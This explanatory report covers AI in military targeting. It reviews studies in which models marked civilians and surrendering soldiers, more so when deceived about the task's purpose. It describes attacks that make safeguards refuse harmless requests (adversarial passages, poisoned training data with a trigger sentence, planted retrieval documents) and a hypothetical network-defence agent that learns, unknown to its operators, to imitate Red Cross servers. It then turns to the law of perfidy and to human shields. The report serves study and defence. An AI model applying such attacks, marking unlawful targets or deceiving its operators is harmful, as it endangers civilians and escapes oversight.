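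Tests of more recent models have not settled the matter. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI asked leading models to mark targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were artificial. The models rarely refused outright, and they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. In satellite images of Minab, Iran, many marked the school that an American strike had hit in February 2026. The study did not directly test compliance with the law of war, but a surrendering soldier is not a lawful target under any reading of it.

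Models differed a great deal. About half identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*. In *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 6 per cent of the time. The other 94 per cent were not necessarily refusals, because GPT-6 Astra may have found nothing to mark. When the researchers misled it about the purpose of the task, its rate rose to 92 per cent. Someone willing to lie to such a model might therefore get much more help from it than an honest officer would.

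### Making a model refuse with planted text

Most research on attacks against safeguards concerns "jailbreaks", which get a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead looked for short passages that would make a safeguard block a harmless request when added to it. The requests were ordinary questions on topics such as mathematics and programming. They mainly tested Llama Guard, a family of models that screen conversations for unsafe content, but also tested chatbots with built-in safety training.

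The attacker has to insert the passage into the template that the user's software wraps around each request, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software or getting the user to install a fake template. The attacker generates the passage by automated trial and error. Results depended heavily on how much the attacker knew about the safeguard. The ranges in this table cover different positions for the passage and, in the first row, different limits on its vocabulary.

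| What the attacker could use | Safeguard attacked | Harmless requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its internal parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 81.8–98.9 |
| Only its responses | Llama Guard 3 | 51.3–86.6 |
| Only its responses | GPT-3.5 | 15.5–52.7 |
| Only its responses | GPT-4o | 12.0–15.5 |
| A passage made for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7 |

The passages could be as short as 30 characters and did not have to contain an obviously dangerous request. They worked best on short questions. Llama Guard 3 was much more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers worked on catching unsafe requests without checking how easily an attacker could provoke false alarms.

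Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing defences. These cut the attack's success rate to about 40 per cent at best, but the safeguard then caught fewer than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones. Protecting a military model this way would reduce provoked refusals but cause much more false compliance and some additional false refusals.

A second kind of attack corrupts the model's training. The researchers used 20 misleading examples to train GPT-3.5 to refuse 77.8 per cent of requests that contained an innocent-looking sentence. The same attack made GPT-4o refuse 12.5 per cent. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might secretly change how its model behaved. A hostile supplier of training data could attempt something similar without the model's maker knowing.

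A planted document can have the same effect without any access to the user's computer or the model's training. Many organisations connect a language model to a store of documents (retrieval-augmented generation). For each question, software finds the most relevant documents, perhaps five, and the model answers from them. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one added document could stop such a system from answering a chosen question, even though the other documents still contained the answer. The paper calls this jamming.

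One part of the document makes the software likely to retrieve it for the chosen question, and the other makes the model decline to answer. The researchers developed the second part by changing it repeatedly and keeping the changes that moved the system's response closer to a refusal. They tested six small open models on 100 questions from each of two large public collections, leaving out questions that the system could not answer to begin with. Depending on the model and the set-up, the planted document stopped the system from answering 28 to 73 per cent of the questions.

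Not all of these are refusals on legal or ethical grounds. The researchers aimed for three kinds of response: that the model lacked information, that answering would be unsafe, or that the answer would be misleading. The attacks aimed at a safety refusal succeeded 31 to 73 per cent of the time, about as often as the others, though the responses varied and did not always give the intended reason. The difference may not matter much to an officer waiting for an answer, but it matters to an investigator, because a response that cites a lack of information gives no hint that a safeguard was involved.

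Models that scored better on standard safety tests were more vulnerable to jamming. Shafran and colleagues think this is partly because those tests reward a reluctance to say unsafe things, which the attack exploits. A low refusal threshold makes models vulnerable in much the same way.

### A staff assistant that reads the enemy's documents

Neither team attacked a military system, and a headquarters would be a harder target. Shafran and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the exact question and could keep sending it to the system. Their method took roughly 5,000 queries per document (about 160 rounds of changes, with around 32 variations in each), and an enemy cannot normally send that many to an intelligence cell's computer.

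An enemy could practise on a similar model, but the resulting attacks would not always work on the target. Shafran and colleagues found that documents made for one small model jammed another at most 19 per cent of the time. Related models are more alike, and the passages Zhang and colleagues made for Llama Guard 3 also blocked 65.8 per cent of harmless requests to Llama Guard 2, though only 27.8 per cent of those to the original Llama Guard. EdgeRunner adapted its military models from gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small, which anyone can download. This makes them cheap to build and easy to run without an internet connection, but it also means an enemy who knows their origin could test attacks on the models they came from.

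Delivering the text would be much easier, because an intelligence assistant reads seized papers, files from captured computers, social media posts and local news, and the enemy may have written much of this material. Staff work also relies on standard forms and recurring reports, so the questions are easier to guess than in a conversation. Shafran and colleagues cite standardised questionnaires as a case where their assumption that the attacker knows the exact question is realistic.

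Some of this material would probably cause refusals without any sabotage. A captured bomb-making manual or a militant group's propaganda is very close to harmful content, and the students' experience with malicious software suggests that a model may decline to analyse such text. An officer will usually attribute such a refusal to an overcautious model, which makes provoked refusals hard to detect.

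Reducing ordinary false refusals saves officers' time and improves security, because refusals provoked by an adversary become easier to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligence cell asks its assistant 200 questions a day and 10 per cent produce an ordinary false refusal. The daily total will be about 20, and chance alone will often move it up or down by four, so five more refusals caused by planted documents would not stand out. If the rate were 1 per cent, the usual total would be two, and a day with seven would look odd.

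If the assistant kept a record of the documents it retrieved for each question, software could also check a suspicious refusal by asking the question again, leaving out a different document each time. If the assistant answers only when a particular document is left out, somebody should look at that document. This would take a few extra seconds of computing per refusal. The check would not work if several planted documents each had the same effect, or if the cause was a passage in the template, which would affect every attempt.

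Automated work needs more care than conversation because a refusal may go unnoticed. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent carrying out a series of tasks may fail silently and report that it has finished. An intelligence summary might then lack a paragraph about the one village where the enemy had planted text to provoke a refusal. An assistant should at least list the documents it declined to process, so that a person can read them.

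The refusal threshold should also depend on the task. False compliance can do little harm when the task is summarising a captured manual for an intelligence officer, so the threshold should be high. Proposing a target can lead directly to unlawful deaths, so the threshold should be much lower. A single threshold for both would either block harmless summaries or let dangerous proposals through. Even with separate thresholds, somebody could assemble an unlawful attack from tasks that each look harmless, such as translating a message, finding an address and working out when a family is at home. A check on each request would miss that, so a force would still need a separate legal review when the results are combined into a proposed strike.

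## False emblems, disguised soldiers and the law of perfidy

An enemy can try to make a weapon hold fire by copying a sign that attackers are legally required to respect. Soldiers used such tricks long before software could refuse an order, and the rules about them are fairly detailed. The main rules are Articles 37 to 39 of Additional Protocol I.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it invites the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, and the person responsible intends to betray that belief. The article's examples include faking a surrender, a wound or civilian status. It expressly allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, which may mislead the enemy about where a tank is or whether it is real, but not about whether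 the law protects it.

Article 38 covers protective emblems and signals, and Article 39 covers flags and uniforms. The table leaves out some exceptions, such as those for spies and for flags at sea.

| Disguise | When the treaty forbids it | Must somebody be killed, injured or captured? |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross or red crescent | Whenever the use is improper | No |
| United Nations emblem | Whenever the UN has not authorised it | No |
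| Uniform of a neutral state | At any time in an armed conflict | No |
| Enemy uniform | During attacks, or to shield, favour or protect military operations | No |
| Civilian clothes | When soldiers use them to kill, injure or capture by betraying the enemy's trust | Yes |
| Camouflage and decoys | Never, if they imitate nothing that the law protects | Not applicable |

The rules on emblems are stricter because misusing an emblem does damage even if no attack follows. If soldiers paint a red cross on an ammunition store and the enemy holds fire, nobody is hurt that day, but the enemy has a reason to doubt the next red cross, which may be on a hospital. Dehn's *Permissible Perfidy?* gives the example of troops who use a flag of truce to gain time for a retreat, which is illegal even though it isn't perfidy.

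An equally strict rule for civilian appearance would be hard to apply, because so many things look civilian. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) point out in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* that armies do not even have to mark their land vehicles. A civilian disguise therefore counts as perfidy only if someone deliberately invites belief in a legal protection, intends to betray that belief, and kills, injures or captures a person as a result. Using the same trick to destroy an empty building is not perfidy. Article 44 also exempts some fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians, provided they carry their weapons openly before and during an attack.

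If the crew of the launcher in the walled yard had hung up a red cross flag and the munition had turned away, they would have breached Article 38 at once. They would not have breached Article 37 if they had then driven off without harming anyone. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, calls this "simple perfidy", a term from the legal scholar Sean Watts for a betrayal that brings only a military advantage. Firing on the soldiers whose attack the flag had stopped would probably be perfidy in the full sense.

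But suppose the crew had hidden the launcher under washing lines and garden furniture, so that the software classified the yard as a family home. No emblem rule would apply, and the disguise would be close to camouflage, at least until the crew attacked from behind it. An enemy can therefore provoke some refusals lawfully. Lawyers disagree about whether killing with military equipment disguised as a civilian object is perfidy. Rogier Bartels argued that it is, and Kevin Jon Heller that it is not, after a bomb in an apparently civilian vehicle killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008.

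### Colombia's hostage rescue, 2008

On 2 July 2008, Colombian forces freed 15 hostages from the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group. One was Ingrid Betancourt, whom FARC had kidnapped in 2002 while she was running for president. According to the press reports Dehn used, the FARC commander holding them, known as César, thought an international aid organisation would fly the hostages to another camp for negotiations. The organisation was fictitious, and the white helicopter that arrived carried intelligence agents and commandos, two of whom posed as a television crew. After 22 minutes, the helicopter took off with the hostages, César and another guerrilla, and the team overpowered the two guerrillas on board.

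Governments and human rights groups praised the rescue. Then photographs emerged of a team member in a bib with the emblem of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners and acts as a neutral go-between in wars. According to a news report reprinted in ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem*, President Álvaro Uribe apologised and said the officer had put the bib on in fear when he saw how many guerrillas were waiting at the landing site. The source of the photographs said they were taken before take-off. In August, Human Rights Watch (2008) called for an independent investigation after a video also showed the emblem on a soldier's vest before the operation began. This evidence seems to rule out Uribe's explanation. According to Swissinfo's *ICRC “deplores” improper use of emblem*, the ICRC said the misuse appeared deliberate.

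Dehn considers it beyond debate that using the bib violated the rule on emblems. Dawn reported that the lawyer for the two captured men said the soldiers' use of the emblem had tricked them, but the rule requires no proof of that. The violation was probably not a war crime, however, because the treaty puts perfidious use of the emblem in its most serious category of violations only if it causes death or serious injury.

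The invented aid organisation is harder to assess. Its emblem was a stylised red bird, which no treaty protects, so Dehn regards the rescue itself as a lawful ruse. But the capture of the two guerrillas fits the treaty's definition of perfidy, because soldiers posing as aid workers led César to believe he must not attack them, then used that belief to seize him.

The opposing argument is that the treaty's ban on perfidious capture did not apply. Additional Protocol I mainly governs wars between states, and both the older treaties and the statute of the International Criminal Court cover only killing and wounding. Dehn found that only 9 of the 25 military manuals in an ICRC study followed the wording that includes capture. He still thinks exempting capture is unwise, because captors only partly control how a capture turns out. The soldiers reportedly struck the two men and injected them with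 a sedative, and either man could have died. That risk is a good reason to ban perfidious capture, but the manuals are weak evidence that such a ban already binds every state.

The day after the rescue, Opinio Juris' *Permissible Ruse or Perfidy* (2008) raised the question of what would happen to FARC's hundreds of other hostages if the group stopped trusting the Red Cross. FARC did not lose that trust at once. According to ICRC's *Colombia* (2008), it asked the Red Cross to collect eight civilians and handed them over on 23 July, a week after Uribe's admission. They had been captives for only six days, so the handover is weak evidence that FARC would have trusted the Red Cross with its more valuable hostages.

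Software that looks only for recognised emblems would have ignored the red bird, but software that infers a relief mission from a white helicopter and apparently unarmed staff could make the same mistake as César. The rule on emblems would not forbid such a disguise.

### The raid on Ibn Sina hospital, 2024

On 29 January 2024, an Israeli team of about 12, dressed as civilians and medical staff, entered Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and killed three men. Israel said that one of them, Mohammed Jalamneh, belonged to Hamas and was planning an imminent attack from the hospital. The others were the brothers Mohammed and Basel Al-Ghazzawi, and Basel was a partly paralysed patient there. The hospital's director said the team had executed the three men in their sleep.

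A group of UN experts said the disguise made the raid, on its face, the war crime of perfidy, according to The Jerusalem Post. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, also thought the raid violated the ban on perfidy, Dawn reported. The argument is that hospital staff and civilians have legal protection from attack, the team pretended to be both, and three people died.

Michael Schmitt replied in the Lieber Institute's *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024) that the public facts did not prove perfidy. The medical clothing broke no rule by itself, because the law protects emblems, medical buildings and medical vehicles, but not white coats. Wearing it could still count as pretending to be a civilian. But Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and in Schmitt's view customary law forbids perfidy only when the aim is to kill or wound.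 The team kept carrying a wheelchair after drawing its weapons, which suggested to Schmitt that they might have come to capture Jalamneh alive.

Schmitt also argued that the pretence ended before the killings. Video showed the team moving through the hospital towards the third floor with weapons out, and by then anyone watching could tell it was a military operation. The law of naval warfare lets a warship sail under a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire, but Article 37 has no such rule on timing for soldiers on land. Schmitt would apply the ban once a team enters the building and starts searching for its targets.

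The wheelchair is weak evidence of what the team intended. The argument about timing is stronger, but it depends on whose belief matters. People in the corridors saw the weapons, but the three men in their room may have seen nothing until the door opened. The disguise had already helped the team get that close.

Diakonia IHL Centre's *The Legal Framework Regulating the Use of Force in the West Bank* (2024) rejects the premise of both arguments. It maintains that violence in the West Bank had not reached the level of active hostilities, so the stricter law enforcement rules applied. Under those rules, the team could use lethal force only if absolutely necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. On that view, the killings were probably unlawful whatever the team wore, so the disguise matters much less.

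This disagreement would be a problem when programming a refusal, because the same order in the same building could be lawful under one body of law and an extrajudicial execution under another, and camera footage cannot establish which body of law applies.

### The aircraft in the September 2025 boat strike

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. New York Times reporters Savage, Schmitt and colleagues later reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, citing unnamed officials, that the aircraft had no military markings or military grey paint and carried its weapons inside. The Pentagon replied that all its aircraft go through a legal review, but neither confirmed nor denied the description. The evidence that the aircraft looked civilian is fairly good, but nobody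 has publicly identified the aircraft.

Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, told the reporters that the strike was a war crime if the paint hid that the aircraft was military and tricked the boat's crew into neither fleeing nor surrendering. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) treats the report as a sign that internal safeguards on American operations are eroding.

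Duke University's *Perfidious planes?* (2026) rejects the accusation, mainly because perfidy requires a specific intent to betray the enemy's trust in a legal protection. The aircraft's transponder was broadcasting a military identity, which makes it less likely that the aircraft was meant to pass as civilian. A source quoted in an earlier New York Times article also said that the people on the boat had noticed a military aircraft following them. The boat then turned back towards Venezuela, which suggests that they saw the aircraft as a threat.

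An analysis in Just Security reached the same conclusion about perfidy but was much more critical of the strike. It argued that there was no armed conflict with the drug gangs, so the law of perfidy did not apply and the killings were unlawful in any case. Even if there had been a conflict, the intent required for perfidy would probably have been missing, because American forces had no need to sneak up on a boat that couldn't escape or fight back. But the strike might then have broken a separate rule that only aircraft with military markings may carry out attacks. Experts disagree about whether that rule applies in conflicts with armed groups.

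The analysis also suggested that there might be no perfidy if the attack targeted the boat and its cargo and the crew's deaths were only a consequence. This argument is less convincing, because a missile fired at an occupied boat is almost certain to kill people.

The transponder is good evidence of what the Americans intended, but it gave the crew no warning, since they probably had no equipment to receive its signal. A person looking at the paint would have classed the aircraft as civilian, while software reading the transponder would have classed it as military. As more armies use software to identify aircraft and other objects, the law will have to specify which of these classifications matters.

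### A false medical convoy that deceives only software

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, describes a hypothetical attack. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit humanitarian transponder codes, move like a medical evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, follows the recommendation. Minutes later the uncrewed convoy releases loitering munitions that cause casualties among the defenders.

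White, Kwik and Velenczei define AI-to-AI perfidy by four elements:

1. One side simulates a protected signal, such as a digital identifier or an electromagnetic signature.
2. It designs the deception to exploit the enemy's recognition software, whether or not people are also fooled.
3. The deception makes the enemy's system comply with the law, for example by withholding fire.
4. The deceiver exploits that compliance to cause human harm.

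The definition covers only deliberate bad faith by the people who design or operate the deceiving system. A provoked refusal would usually meet the third element, but is not enough by itself. A convoy that used the same false signals only to deliver ammunition would not meet the fourth element, nor would one whose munitions destroyed only unmanned vehicles. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of a legal guide to cyber operations, likewise excludes operations that only damage property. As armies replace crews with machines, the ban on perfidy will cover less of the deception armies use against each other. Article 38 could still forbid the false transponder codes, because it protects recognised signals as well as emblems.

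### Whether the law requires a human to be deceived

The treaty describes perfidy as leading an adversary "to believe" something. In his 2024 article, Kwik took the preliminary view that the adversary must be human. He argued that machines cannot be fooled, because they only execute their programming. He accepted that the case for perfidy is stronger when an operator cancels a strike after software has wrongly labelled the target as protected. He also mentioned the alternative of treating the software as an extension of its user's will, so that fooling the software would count as fooling the user.

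The dispute is older than Kwik's article. Price (2020) reports that it divided the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations. A majority thought deceiving a machine could violate the ban, while a minority replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement". Price sides with the minority because he takes confidence to mean human trust.

In their 2026 article, White, Kwik and Velenczei reach the opposite conclusion from Kwik's earlier one. They propose a functional test, under which a machine relies on a protective signal if the signal makes it hold fire as the law would require. They argue that the ban exists to keep such signals dependable, whether a person or a machine receives them. They also describe a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected people, the easier those systems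 are to exploit. If the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore protective signals.

This is a strong argument about what the law should achieve, but it will be harder to use in a criminal trial. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime, which Dehn reprints, requires the accused to have invited the confidence of "one or more persons" and then killed or injured "such person or persons". In the convoy scenario, the soldiers who were hit may never have known that a convoy existed. A court might accept that the commander who set the system to spare medical vehicles had trusted medical signals in advance, and that the enemy betrayed that trust. But the commander would also have to be killed or injured. So a state could breach Article 37 through such an attack without anyone being guilty of perfidy before that court.

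### Signals that no person would recognise

The convoy in the scenario used real humanitarian codes, which a human radio operator could also have understood. White, Kwik and Velenczei mention that a vehicle could instead broadcast what seems to be random noise, which leads the enemy's AI to classify it as a medical convoy. Such signals are one type of adversarial input, which the section on misleading patterns explains. The table applies both readings, assuming that the deceiver then kills enemy soldiers in each case.

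| What the deceiver does | If only humans can be deceived | If a machine's reliance counts |
|---|---|---|
| Paints a false red cross, and an operator watching the video cancels the strike | Perfidy | Perfidy |
| Sends a real humanitarian code, and software holds fire by itself | No perfidy, but probably misuse of a protected signal | Perfidy |
| Sends noise that software labels "medical", and an operator cancels the strike because of the label | Arguably perfidy | Perfidy |
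| Sends noise that software labels "medical", and the software holds fire by itself | No perfidy, and probably no misuse of a signal | Perfidy, if the deceiver intended that label |
| Uses a pattern that prevents software from detecting the vehicle at all | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |

The fourth row provides the best argument against the human-only reading. Noise is not a recognised emblem or signal, so if it is not perfidy, probably none of these rules forbids it. The noise is also the same in the third and fourth rows, so under the human-only reading the deceiver's guilt would depend on whether the victim had an operator on duty, which the deceiver might not know.

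The last two rows are hard to tell apart under the functional reading. Kwik's 2024 article distinguishes an input that forces software to output a protected label from one that only stops it from recognising a target, and notes that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish for the first. Henderson and colleagues draw a similar line for an underwater drone shaped like a fish. If the enemy leaves it alone because it looks harmless, the disguise is closer to camouflage than to a claim of legal protection.

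A deceiver may know only that a signal stops the enemy's weapon from firing, not which label the software applied. Perfidy under the functional reading would then be very hard to prove. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect states to say that their learning systems produced such results by accident, and testing that excuse would require access to the systems and their design records. A log of aborts, like the one Galliott and Scholz proposed, would also help if it recorded the label behind each refusal, because the victim could then look for the same unusual signal across many refusals labelled "medical".

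### Software that could learn to pose as the Red Cross

*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese for the Lieber Institute, examines deception that nobody intends. (IHL is international humanitarian law.) It considers AI agents that defend military computer networks. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and keeps those that bring it closer to a goal, such as fewer successful attacks.

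An agent of this kind might find in its data that attackers target ICRC systems less often, or read online that the ICRC has legal protection. Defensive agents can often create decoys that make a network look like something else. If making a military server resemble an ICRC server reduces attacks from a law-abiding enemy, the agent may start disguising servers this way without its operators knowing. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible but report no case of an agent doing it.

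The law treats this very differently from the convoy. A purely defensive disguise would not be perfidy, because it harms nobody and nobody intended to betray anyone. But it would probably breach the rule on emblems, which Kwik and Wiese read as absolute. On their reading, it doesn't matter whether the operators foresaw the misuse, or whether the attacker it deceived was a person or another AI. The treaty's wording supports this reading for the red cross and red crescent. For other protective signs, including the one for cultural property, Article 38 forbids only deliberate misuse, so an agent that taught itself to imitate a museum's marking might not put its owner in breach.

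On a computer network, a copied website that displays a red cross fairly clearly uses an emblem, but lawyers disagree about whether internet addresses, domain names and the data that describe network traffic can also count as emblems. Kwik and Wiese think the agent would be allowed to pose as an ordinary civilian network as long as it remained purely defensive. The legality of posing as an enemy network is more doubtful. Some lawyers would forbid it only in support of an attack, but Article 39 also mentions shielding military operations, which is what a defensive agent does.

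Kwik and Wiese recommend extra training in which people specify the signs, domains and addresses that an agent must never imitate. They concede that this is technically difficult to combine with reinforcement learning when an agent has a very large number of possible actions. They also want protected organisations to adopt digital emblems that are hard to forge, which a later section covers.

A list of forbidden names would prevent the most obvious misuse, but an agent could still discover that some unlisted feature, such as the timing of its network traffic, makes the enemy's software treat it as an aid organisation. Operators could check for this by regularly scanning their own network from outside, using the kind of recognition software an attacker might use, to see whether it classifies any military system as a hospital or relief agency.

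## Human shields in Mosul and Gaza

A human shield is a protected person whose presence a fighting force uses to deter an attack on a military target. Unlike a false red cross, this tactic can still work after the attacker recognizes it, because civilians placed beside a rocket launcher are still civilians.

If enough civilians are close to the launcher, attacking it may be unlawful. A refusal is then correct, even though the enemy arranged it, so an enemy willing to endanger civilians could exploit even software that never made a legal mistake. A refusal counts as a provoked refusal only if the law would still have allowed the strike, perhaps because the launcher was about to fire on a barracks and few of the civilians were likely to die.

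### What the law requires of each side

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack, or to "shield, favour or impede military operations". Under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. An attacker who finds human shields must still take feasible precautions, such as choosing a different weapon, and must cancel the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

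The defender has a separate duty under Article 58 to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Just Security's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* explains that failing in this duty is not in itself a war crime. Using human shields is a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor must prove that the accused moved civilians or took advantage of their location, and intended by doing so to shield a military objective or to help or hinder military operations. The court can try this crime only if it was committed in an international armed conflict, normally a war between states.

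Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give harm to human shields when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual seemed to say that such harm could never make an attack disproportionate, whether or not the shields had volunteered, according to Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*. In December 2016 the Pentagon revised the manual to require feasible precautions to reduce the risk to shields, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*. Haque (2017), in *Misdirected*, called the changes a partial correction.

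Most of the remaining dispute concerns voluntary shields. In November 2006 the Israeli military warned Mohammed Baroud, a commander of a Palestinian armed group in Gaza, that it was about to bomb his house. Hundreds of people crowded into the house and onto its roof, and Israel called off the strike. Michael Schmitt argues in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* that people who voluntarily shield a target are taking a direct part in hostilities and lose their immunity from attack while they do so. Bouchié de Belle replies in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* that they are still civilians and must count in full in the proportionality assessment.

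The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a position between these two. Its guidance treats volunteers as participants only if they physically obstruct an attack, according to *Human shields* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Baroud's neighbours could not physically stop a bomb, so on this view they kept their protection. This view is also the easiest to program, because a camera over the roof could count the people on it but could not tell whether they had come willingly or been forced there at gunpoint.

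### Mosul, 2016–2017

The jihadist group Islamic State had held the Iraqi city of Mosul since June 2014. Iraqi forces, with air support from a US-led coalition, fought from October 2016 to July 2017 to retake it. *Report on the Protection of Civilians* (2017), by the UN mission in Iraq (UNAMI), found that Islamic State had used thousands of civilians as shields. Its fighters usually gathered people in buildings and then fired from those buildings. The UN's human rights office also reported rocket launchers and snipers on the roofs of family homes, according to UN News' *Amid battle for Mosul, ISIL forcing civilians ‘squarely in harm’s way’* (2016). On 1 June 2017 Islamic State killed at least 163 civilians who were trying to flee one neighbourhood, reportedly to keep people there as shields.

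Shielding sometimes stopped an attack. On 5 March 2017, Islamic State put 51 civilians on the ground floor of a house in western Mosul. UNAMI's sources said Iraqi forces stopped firing when they saw the civilians. The next day the soldiers reached the house and rescued 48 people, including three children they had wounded by blasting their way in.

Airstrikes continued elsewhere. In an investigation carried in VOA's *Cost of Victory in Mosul*, the Associated Press reported that Islamic State had packed hundreds of families into schools and government buildings, expecting their presence to deter airstrikes and artillery, but it had not. After the Iraqi advance stalled in late December 2016, the Pentagon let more ground commanders call in airstrikes, with less oversight. The UN recorded 29 civilians killed by airstrikes in the battle for eastern Mosul and 461 in the battle for the west.

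The deadliest strike came on 17 March 2017 in the al-Jadida district, when a coalition aircraft dropped one bomb on a house to kill two snipers and the building collapsed. In the coalition's own inquiry, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, Isler (2017) counted 105 civilians dead and could not account for another 36. Isler concluded that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than a fifth of the building, but that it had set off a much larger quantity of explosives that Islamic State had stored there.

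Accounts differ on whether these people were human shields. Witnesses told the UN that Islamic State had forced at least 140 civilians into a house and put snipers on its roof. According to Isler, Islamic State had driven the families from their homes, and they sheltered in the house voluntarily after a neighbour invited them in. Islamic State fighters knew the families were there and may have taken advantage of their presence. But the coalition maintained that neither it nor the Iraqi forces knew about the families, and civilians cannot deter an attacker who is unaware of them.

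Fighters may also use civilians as bait. Colonel Joseph Scrocca, a coalition spokesman, said that month that Islamic State had stopped using civilians as shields and was now hiding them in buildings to bait the coalition into attacking, so that the public outcry would deter later strikes. *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation* (Cronk, 2017) reports that the coalition had filmed fighters forcing civilians into a building and then firing from it. An eyewitness account in the UN report fits this explanation. After airstrikes on 30 March, the witness said, Islamic State stopped families from collecting their relatives' bodies until it had filmed the bodies.

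The outcry had some effect. The Associated Press found that the offensive paused for three weeks after the al-Jadida strike, and that Iraqi special forces were told to request strikes on gardens and roads beside the enemy rather than on buildings. Special forces officers said their troops soon went back to fighting as before.

An AI that could refuse strikes would probably not have saved the people in al-Jadida. Defense Daily reported that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days before the strike. The investigator found that the officer who approved the strike would not have done so if he had known how many people were inside. Software with the same information would have estimated a low probability that the strike was unlawful and let it go ahead. A system that checks for civilians may refuse a strike when human shields are visible but can still approve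 one that kills hidden shields.

The UN counted at least 2,521 civilians killed in the whole campaign, including those whom Islamic State murdered, and called this an absolute minimum. The Associated Press put the toll between 9,000 and 11,000. It attributed about a third of the deaths to Iraqi and coalition bombardment and a third to Islamic State, and could not determine who had caused the rest. The coalition acknowledged 326 deaths and called it "simply irresponsible" to focus on casualties it had caused inadvertently. Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* accused Islamic State of systematically using human shields, and Iraqi and coalition forces of unlawful attacks. Some civilians were near fighters because the Iraqi government had told families to stay in their homes, not because Islamic State had forced them to be there.

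### Gaza

Israel and Hamas, the armed group that took control of Gaza in 2007, each accuse the other of using human shields.

There is strong evidence that Hamas places its forces among civilians. In July 2024 The New York Times described fighters who wore civilian clothes, moved through tunnels under residential areas and kept weapons in houses. It drew on Hamas's videos and on interviews with Hamas members and Israeli soldiers. Israel argues that Hamas hides behind the population and is therefore responsible for many of the civilian deaths. Hamas denies using human shields. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas official, told the Associated Press in 2014 that there had been some mistakes over where fighters launched rockets, but argued that Gaza is one continuous urban area.

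Crowding explains some of this, though it hardly explains digging tunnels under people's homes. But fighting from a populated area can breach the duty in Article 58 without being shielding, which requires intent to use civilians as protection. A UN mission that investigated the 2008–09 war found that Palestinian armed groups had fired from urban areas, but found no evidence that they had forced civilians to stay nearby. Better evidence of intent comes from July 2014, when a Hamas spokesman, Sami Abu Zuhri, praised people who had gone onto roofs to protect houses from Israeli aircraft. He said the method had proved effective and urged others to use it.

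Israeli troops have instead used Palestinians for dangerous tasks. In the West Bank, soldiers sent residents to the doors of wanted men until Israel's High Court banned the practice in 2005. In 2010 an Israeli military court convicted two soldiers of making a nine-year-old boy in Gaza open bags they suspected were booby-trapped.

During the war that began in October 2023, The New York Times reported that at least 11 Israeli squads had forced captured Palestinians to scout buildings and tunnels in Gaza. In May 2025 the Associated Press interviewed seven Palestinians who said soldiers had used them as shields in Gaza or the West Bank, and two Israeli soldiers who said they had taken part. The Israeli military replied that it strictly prohibits the practice and was investigating several cases. Victims and soldiers agree, so it is hard to doubt that this happened, but such interviews cannot establish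 how often.

One of these men said that soldiers had dressed him in army fatigues and fixed a camera to his forehead. The soldiers apparently wanted someone else to be the first to encounter any bomb or ambush. They were not trying to make Hamas hold fire. Software that refused to attack civilians would not have protected him, because he would have looked like an Israeli soldier to a camera on the other side.

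### The American limit of 30 civilians

Armies have sometimes set numerical limits on the civilian deaths that a commander may accept. Defense Daily traces the American limits to 7 October 2001, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. According to Peter Gersten, a retired officer who ran the drone cell, the US military command for the region then held a conference to make strikes easier to approve by agreeing on numbers in advance, mainly so that lawyers could not second-guess commanders.

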